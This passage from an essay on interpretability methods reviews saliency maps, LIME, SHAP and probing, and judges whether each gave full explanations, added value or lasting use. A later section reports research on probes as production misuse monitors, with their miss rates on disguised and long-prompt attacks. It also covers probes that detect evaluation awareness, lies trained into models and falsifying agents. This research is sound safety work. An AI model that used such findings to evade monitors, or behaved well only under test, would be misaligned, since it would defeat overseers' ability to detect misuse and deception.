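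In a more discouraging follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They also asked 200 participants to judge a classifier of dog breeds. Half were not told what to look for, and none of the explanation methods helped them find the shortcut. SmoothGrad, the only saliency method in that experiment, did not reliably help even the participants who had been warned. In a separate comparison without participants, saliency maps sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the network did not use.

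These results are hard to reconcile with the wolves and huskies experiment, where nobody told the participants about the snow. The difference may be partly because snow or grass was visible in the pictures they studied, whereas a map cannot highlight a hospital tag in a picture that has no tag. Whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts is also still partly open, since *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of measuring success and concludes that some may.

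### The replies to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld argued that the 2018 results depended on the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and correct maps for the two would then look similar. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something. In one, they paired photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one. Both it and the plain gradient passed, which led them to suspect that the test is too weak to tell good methods from bad.

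Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test measures similarity. Two images of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. This may partly explain why plain gradients, which are noisy, did so well. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's behaviour in place. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should mark it as unimportant both before and after randomisation. Many modern networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output. They concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should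 not be used to rank the methods whose maps do.

These replies make the failures of 2018 less damning. Guided backpropagation does depend on the network, at least on tasks designed to show this, and Integrated Gradients passes if the test takes the signs of its attributions into account. But a method that depends on the network may still describe it wrongly. On the ordinary photographs that people want explained, guided backpropagation still produces similar maps for trained and random networks, so the maps are a poor way to notice that something is wrong.

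The tests also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions without retraining, but it did worse than both when Hooker and colleagues retrained on ImageNet. Without an independent record of what a network relied on, nobody can say which test is right. Researchers still use the randomisation test as a first check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier, and others have adapted it to SAEs and circuits.

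### Where the maps are still useful

Saliency maps remain a quick way to check an image classifier for a suspected flaw. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on hospital tags can compute maps for tagged images and see whether the maps highlight the tags. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues supports this use for visible shortcuts, but not for subtle ones such as a blurred background.

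The same calculation works on text, scoring words instead of pixels. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that developers of language models use it instead of attention weights, which record how strongly each word draws on the others.

Researchers who look for circuits also use gradients inside the model, in a technique called attribution patching. To estimate how changing an internal activation would affect an output, they multiply the gradient of the output with respect to that activation by the proposed change. If the gradient is 2 and the activation would fall from 0.7 to 0.2, the estimated effect is 2 × (0.2 − 0.7) = −1. Researchers can estimate effects for a huge number of components at once, then make the most promising changes and measure what happens. Saturation affects these estimates as it does saliency maps, but here researchers can detect a bad estimate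 by testing it directly.

### Cheap to make, expensive to check

Saliency maps failed because their faithfulness was poor, and it had probably been poor from the start. Network size was not the cause, since guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test on small digit classifiers as well as on Inception. Computation did not hold the maps back either. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the version of Integrated Gradients that Hooker and colleagues used takes 25 such rounds. Testing the maps took far more computation, because Hooker and colleagues trained five new networks on each of 540 altered image sets, or 2,700 networks in all.

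Saliency maps failed as full explanations. Each map covers only one input and doesn't show what the network does with the regions it highlights. Later impossibility theorems also set limits on feature attribution in general.

The *added-value claim* held in a few settings with small image classifiers, most clearly for one that told wolves from huskies. Even there, maps were compared with having no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a large study by Nguyen and others in which maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images. None of these experiments involved a frontier model, so the claim counts as a failure at that scale.

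Saliency maps remain useful for some purposes. Engineers still use them to check suspicions about image models, and researchers now also use gradients in circuit analysis to generate hypotheses, which they then try to confirm with experiments.

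## Why did LIME and SHAP spread without explaining large models?

Most saliency maps need a gradient, which decision trees don't have. LIME and SHAP need only a model that someone can run on altered inputs, so they work on almost anything. This suited banks and insurers, which often use large collections of decision trees as models, and SHAP became one of their standard tools. Neither method has had comparable success with large language models. One reason is that the computation they need rises steeply with the number of inputs. The other, which applies to models of any size, is that the scores often don't measure what people use them to find out.

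### LIME: a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They reasoned that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly for inputs close to the one that needs explaining. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME takes four steps:

1. It divides the email into parts that a person can recognise, in this case words. For an image, it uses patches of similar pixels.
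2. It makes thousands of copies of the email with random words missing, and runs the classifier on each.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. It picks a handful of words and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which of those words are present.

The fitted model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

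Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original. The user chooses σ, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 1 counts about half as much as a copy at distance 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it counts only a twentieth as much.

In one test, a classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The test messages came from the same collection, so the problem did not show up in the accuracy figure.

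Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME can't explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", the presence or absence of image patches can't express the reason. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit, although the user can measure how bad the fit is.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and five other methods all present a prediction as a base value plus a contribution from each feature. They showed that only one set of contributions meets three conditions. The base value and the contributions must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must contribute zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution must not fall.

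The solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For feature i out of n, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. So φᵢ is the change in v when feature i becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

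Suppose a model scores loan applications from 0 to 100 using income, credit history and debt, and gives one applicant 76.

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Income | 60 |
| History | 50 |
| Debt | 30 |
| Income and history | 80 |
| Income and debt | 50 |
| History and debt | 40 |
| All three | 76 |

Three features can be added in six orders. Income comes first in two of them and adds 20 points each time. It adds 30 when it follows history alone and 20 when it follows debt alone. It comes last in the other two and adds 36 each time. Its average contribution is (20 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 36 + 36) / 6 = 27. The same calculation gives 17 for history and −8 for debt. The three values sum to 27 + 17 − 8 = 36, which is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score of 40.

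LIME's hand-picked weights don't generally produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found weights that do, which turned LIME's procedure into Kernel SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values.

Most models need a value for every input, but the formula doesn't specify how to fill in an unknown feature. Suppose a model uses only income, which raises an applicant's score by 20 points, and house value always rises and falls with income. Interventional SHAP replaces an unknown income with a random applicant's, so income gets all 20 points. Conditional SHAP instead fills in an income that fits the known house value. Either feature then reveals the other, so each gets 10 points, although the model never uses house value. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions of the most popular SHAP algorithm for trees give different scores whenever features are correlated.

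### The cost of exact values

A model with n features has 2ⁿ sets of features to evaluate. The loan model has 8, a model with 20 features has about a million, and a language model given a prompt of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) has about 10³⁰¹.

Sampling avoids most of this work but makes the scores noisy. Adding 1,000 tokens to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, takes 1,001 runs and gives one estimate per token. Suppose a typical token's estimate varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.05, while its true contribution is 0.001. Averaging over n orders divides the error by √n, so making the error as small as the contribution takes (0.05 / 0.001)² = 2,500 orders, or about 2.5 million runs.

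*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes TreeSHAP, a faster way to compute SHAP values for decision trees. Its running time grows with T × L × D² for T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, whereas the direct method needs T × L × M × 2ᴹ steps for M features. For 100 trees with 32 leaves, a depth of 5 and 30 features, TreeSHAP takes 80,000 steps instead of about 10¹⁴.

Neural networks have no such shortcut in general. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing a model's average output. It is at least as hard because the SHAP values for an input add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. That average is easy to compute for decision trees and linear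 regression, but for logistic regression and a common type of neural network, computing it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to other versions of SHAP in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. In the table, "fast" means computing time grows only as a power of the problem's size, and "hard" means NP-hard or worse.

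| Model | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, linear regression, ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that take a majority vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

Computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is hard even in the simplest version of SHAP, which replaces unknown features with fixed reference values. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, 2025) shows an exception for simplified "binarized" networks, where the computation is manageable if the width of the layers is fixed, but still hard if only the depth is fixed. This is little help with language models, whose layers are thousands of units wide. These are worst-case results for exact values, so they don't rule out good approximations, but Kernel SHAP, the usual approximation, has no formal guarantee.

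### When methods conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often got conflicting results. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

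Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. On photographs divided into labelled regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95 percent of their top regions. But the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, disagreed strongly on photographs. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001. Sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores.

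Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. If a model's output is 5x, the gradient is 5 for everyone, while SHAP gives 5 times the difference between x and its average, so someone with an average x gets a SHAP score of 0. Both numbers are correct, but the gradient describes the effect of changing x, and the SHAP score describes how far this person's x moves the output from its average. Users often don't know which of the two they need.

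In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a network that predicted defendants' risk scores. When participants thought two explanations conflicted, they often chose between them based on a method's theory or publication date, or on which explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on something absurd will look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

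LIME can also give different explanations for the same prediction, because each run draws new random copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get little weight, but this weighting also leaves fewer copies with much influence on the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that fitting LIME introduces. Drawing more copies reduces the noise. Krishna and colleagues found 500 enough for news sentences of about 44 words, but longer texts would generally need more.

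### The impossibility theorems

People often use SHAP scores to answer two kinds of questions. A rejected loan applicant needs to know whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags needs to know whether the output responds to them at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP may do no better than guessing on either kind of question.

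Their main theorem covers every method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

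The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

The scores can mislead even when a model has only one feature. Suppose the reference applicant has a credit score of 500 and a 20 percent chance of approval, while our applicant has a score of 700 and a 70 percent chance. Completeness requires an attribution of +50 percentage points. The attribution is the same whether the chance of approval is still rising at 700 or peaked at 650 and is now falling, but the applicant needs opposite advice in the two cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models exist for any two local behaviours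 and any attribution.

Trained networks might be less extreme than these counterexamples, so they also tested milder cases. For one simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image results are weaker evidence because the experiment tested attributions for individual pixels, which few users care about.

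The theorem leaves several options open. Attribution works for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. Researchers can also change a feature and rerun the model. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether ten pixels matter, while raising no false alarms and catching over 90 percent of real effects. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Scoring features in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, but it gives a positive result for groups.

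A model's builder can also manipulate such explanations to hide what the model relies on.

### Why banks use them anyway

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81 percent of firms using AI used some explanation method and 64 percent used SHAP. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and accounted for 32 percent of uses. SHAP is therefore popular where it takes little computation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that classical machine learning, which includes gradient boosting, was still the most widely adopted kind of AI, at 75 percent, just ahead of generative AI at 71 percent.

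Regulators have encouraged this use, with reservations. *Managing explanations*, written for the Bank for International Settlements by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), describes guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors. Under this guidance, an insurer's use of a complex model could depend on using tools such as Shapley values or LIME, provided that the insurer recognises their limits. The paper lists several limits, including explanations that are unfaithful or change drastically after small changes to the input, and the lack of an agreed way to check correctness. CDBF, a Swiss source on banking law, similarly advises banks to include SHAP and LIME tests in independent reviews and to train staff on what these techniques can't do.

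The insurance guidance includes a sample explanation in which driving history had a 40 percent impact on a customer's premium. The customer might well conclude that a better record would lower the premium a lot, but the impossibility theorems show that this doesn't follow. A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000", is safer because it describes the model's output for a changed input.

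SHAP values do have a definite meaning, since they divide the gap between one prediction and the average among the model's inputs. If postcode accounts for much of that gap in many rejected loan applications, an auditor has good reason to investigate, even without knowing how a different postcode would have affected the decisions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defends this limited use of explanations as one signal alongside other ways of testing a model. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often, which would spare users some confusion but wouldn't ensure that the explanations are correct.

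### Shapley values for language models

Researchers have adapted Shapley values to language models mainly by simplifying the problem. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores the tokens in a model's context by how much they contributed to its response. It replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, which works by finding similar stored examples, and computes exact Shapley values for that. The scores are therefore faithful to the language model only to the extent that the nearest-neighbour model matches it.

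*TracLLM* (2025) searches long contexts in rounds, scoring groups of text and splitting the highest-scoring ones further. If a search keeps five groups and halves each, it has ten to score, and exact Shapley values take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 model runs. *TracLLM* proves that a group containing relevant text gets a positive score when any one relevant passage is enough to produce the answer, or when the model needs all of them. These are idealised cases, and real prompts can fall anywhere between them.

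*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) assigns values to an AI agent's skills instead of to words. Ten skills have only 1,024 combinations, but testing each combination may require running a long task. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same combination can give different results and may need several runs.

Even exact attribution scores would leave most of a language model unexplained. They might show that one sentence in a prompt led a model to recommend a drug, but not how the model used that sentence. Davies and Khakzar recount that, with general-purpose models, researchers turned from explaining single outputs to studying what the models had learned and what algorithms they carry out internally, which attribution was never designed to show.

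### Wide adoption, weak explanation

LIME and SHAP failed to fully explain models of any size. A bank can have exact SHAP values for every customer and still be unable to tell from them how its model's prediction would change if one customer's income rose.

The *added-value claim* sometimes held for small models. LIME exposed a flaw in the newsgroup classifier that a standard accuracy test had missed. But for specific questions, taking a gradient or rerunning the model is often more reliable than SHAP. The claim fails at frontier scale for now, because there is no good evidence that Shapley scores reveal problems that deleting a passage and rerunning the model would miss.

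SHAP is the clearest success so far on the *residual-use claim*, but the quality of its explanations has little to do with that. SHAP takes little compute for tree models, always produces a score, and gives firms something to show a regulator. Users rarely have an independent record of the model's reasons that could prove the score wrong. If frontier laboratories still use sparse dictionaries in 2028, that would therefore be weak evidence that the dictionaries' explanations are faithful.

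## Did probing fail, or only lose its original claim?

Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP score a model's inputs, whereas probes read the activations inside it. Around 2020, probing lost credibility as a way of explaining networks, when researchers showed that a network may not use a property that a probe can read accurately. Yet by January 2026, Google and Anthropic had both built probes into the systems that guard their commercial models against misuse. None of the other old methods has such a clear use on models of that size.

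### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers run a finished network on labelled examples and record its activations h at one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network's own weights don't change.

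Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and one of its layers has two neurons. The second neuron's activation, h₂, is about 0.9 for past-tense reviews and about 0.1 for present-tense ones. A probe with w = (0, 5) and b = −2.5 gives σ(2) = 0.88 for past-tense reviews and σ(−2) = 0.12 for present-tense ones, so it can separate the two.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In a 50-layer image classifier, their probes identified the object in a picture more accurately at each successive stage, and errors fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent near the output. They noted that the raw bytes of an image file contain all the information in the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize a lion from them. A linear probe measures how easily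 a very simple classifier can use the information.

Probing originally asked only whether information about some factor is present in a given part of a model. Researchers who studied language models later drew stronger conclusions. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes how some of them took a probe's success as evidence of how the model did its task, and how linear probes in particular gained a reputation for revealing the features a model uses.

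### Control tasks

An accurate probe may have learned the property during its own training, relying little on the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 that the real task used for parts of speech. "Dog" might always get label 17 and "ran" label 3. The labels are arbitrary, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

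The results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, were as follows.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about where a model represents something. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

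Control tasks work best for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. They also test only the probe, so even a highly selective probe may find something the network does not use.

### Present but unused

In the film-review example, suppose the next layer computes its score as 4h₁ + 0h₂. The tense probe is still accurate, but changing h₂ has no effect on the score. Whether a network uses a property depends on what later layers do with the activations. A probe's accuracy depends on the activations and the labels, so even high accuracy can't by itself show that the network uses the property.

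Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover information a network does not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations. Without these, accuracy fell to about 63 percent for both networks, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

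Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the letter "c" appeared at random and was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect it, and they did so better in networks with more units. The probed layers had at most 600 units, but the result suggests that larger networks keep more information that is irrelevant to the task. If so, detecting information with a probe is weaker evidence that a network uses it when the network is larger.

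### Amnesic probing

The natural remedy is to delete the property and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT, another language model from 2018:

1. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed from the activations the directions that it relied on.
2. They trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
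3. They passed the altered activations to BERT's final stage and measured how well it still predicted words.
4. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any removal can do damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy, nothing removed | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
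| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

BERT's final stage clearly depended on parts of speech. Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes could detect them accurately. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing a property, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

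The phrase-boundary result has limits. BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers, and it could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Their procedure also removes anything correlated with the property and leaves in whatever a linear probe can't detect.

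Amnesic probing can therefore show that a property matters, if someone thought to test for it, but not what the model does with the property. A direction that is good for detection also doesn't necessarily give control over behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied false answers by language models and found that pushing activations along the probe's direction didn't fix the answers in any of seven models.

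### Probes as production monitors

A monitor only has to raise an alarm at the right time, and it can do that without explaining anything as long as the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest was a linear probe that scores every token and averages the scores. It failed on long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A harmful request of 50 tokens is one part in 18,000 of such a prompt, so averaging hides it. Their preferred probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, then averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They trained both probes on short prompts and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to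 classify the same requests.

| | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that an AI had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
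| Overall error, weighted mainly towards false alarms | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The windowed probe performed nearly as well overall as the language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It was much worse at catching disguised attacks, and a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. Sending it 8 percent of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

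*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which has a similar design. A linear probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the probe's and the classifier's scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system used about an eighth of the compute of an earlier two-stage system without probes, which had a slightly lower refusal rate of 0.036 percent.

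A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe also nearly matched the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 recorded attempts to bypass the safeguards, and the two together were substantially more accurate than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that activations contain useful signals that are harder to get from the text.

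### Tests, lies and shifting data

Researchers also use probes to study evaluation awareness, information inside a model that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal grew steadily with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), every model tested had a layer where a probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7.

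It is harder to establish what these probes respond to. That 2026 study tested its probes on 100 everyday conversations and 100 items from an honesty benchmark, which also differ in topic and style, so the probes could be responding to those differences. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. This comparison guards against the crudest shortcuts but can't rule out subtler ones.

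Lie detection has run into the same problem. A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary linear probes did best, ahead of versions built on sparse autoencoders. The Apollo study reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with 1 percent false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2 percent.

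Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. When prompts told the models to lie, detection was generally better for more capable models. Detection was much worse for lies that the researchers had trained into models with 27 billion weights. One of these models had learned to assume that the user was female, and to deny making that assumption when asked. For the probes and a classifier based on output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 (guessing scores 0.5). A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for lies that were visible in that reasoning.

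Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many lie detectors respond to whether an answer follows instructions instead of whether it is true. They asked Llama 3.3 questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared the probes' scores for a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually rated the wrong answer that followed instructions as more truthful. In their training data, honest answers had also tended to follow instructions. A new probe, trained on data that separated the two, got every such case right and performed well when models played characters with false beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that the new probe also responds to other things besides truth that they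 haven't found.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9 percent of the falsifying agents, and at 2 percent it caught 56.8 percent. At the 2 percent setting, an honest agent that takes 50 turns would trigger about one false alarm on average.

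Methods other than probes fail in this way too. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) reports that whole language models trained to detect lies got an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Misuse monitors have an easier job because experts can label harmful requests, whereas to label a lie, researchers must first establish what the model believes.

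### Why detection scaled and explanation didn't

Probes take less compute relative to the model as models grow. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the computation in a linear probe but roughly quadruples the computation in the model. The objections of 2019 and 2020 also matter much less when a probe is used as a monitor. A probe that learns part of the task itself is a problem for studying the network, but that learning is useful for catching attacks. Google's best probes are nonlinear, so they can learn more of the task than a linear probe could.

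A monitor doesn't need access to the model that misbehaved. The *AgentDecept* probe detected falsification in transcripts from Gemini by reading the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe had no information about Gemini's internal workings, so its success can't be evidence of how Gemini came to falsify anything.

Scale did not improve explanation to a comparable degree. Researchers still have to choose the property in advance, test whether the model uses it, and then find out how. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many criticisms of probing, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to this method.

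Whether probing failed therefore depends on the claim being judged. A forecaster in 2020 who judged it by how well it explains models would have been right to expect little, but wrong to conclude that it would be useless on large models. Recording only one result per method would leave out one of these findings.

Probing failed on the *full-explanation claim*, even for networks that are tiny by today's standards. Ravichander and colleagues showed in such networks that a probe can read a property the network doesn't use. Amnesic probing can test whether a network uses a property, but only one property at a time.

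The *added-value claim* held at frontier scale for detecting misuse. Two companies, each evaluating its own systems, found that probes perform close to language-model classifiers while using a tiny fraction of the computing. Anthropic also found that adding a probe catches attacks that its classifier misses. The claim hasn't held for every purpose. *Detection Without Correction* found that, for detecting false answers, a model's confidence in its own output was at least competitive with probes in all but the smallest models. No probe yet detects lies dependably.

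Probing clearly still has a practical use, since two leading developers run probes on live traffic. This use is supported by measured error rates, unlike SHAP's popularity with banks.

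## What base rate do the four histories give?

All four old methods failed to explain networks fully, and all four are still in use. The forecast for sparse dictionaries and circuit analysis therefore depends on which of the three claims it is about. The strongest published argument from track record doesn't separate the claims; it contains one verdict per method and a pessimistic overall conclusion.

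### The argument from track record

In May 2025 AI Frontiers published an essay by Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had criticised interpretability for years, and Laura Hiscott. They reviewed five lines of work that had caused excitement and found that none had "stood the test of time". They called the returns "roughly nonexistent", recommended spending less on mechanistic interpretability, and advised planning on the assumption that it won't succeed. They also argued that a huge model can't be compressed into a short explanation, but that argument doesn't depend on the track record of past work.

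The five cases vary in quality. The first is feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that the images are often too strange to interpret and that neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is a fair criticism of treating each neuron as one concept, an assumption that sparse dictionary methods don't make.

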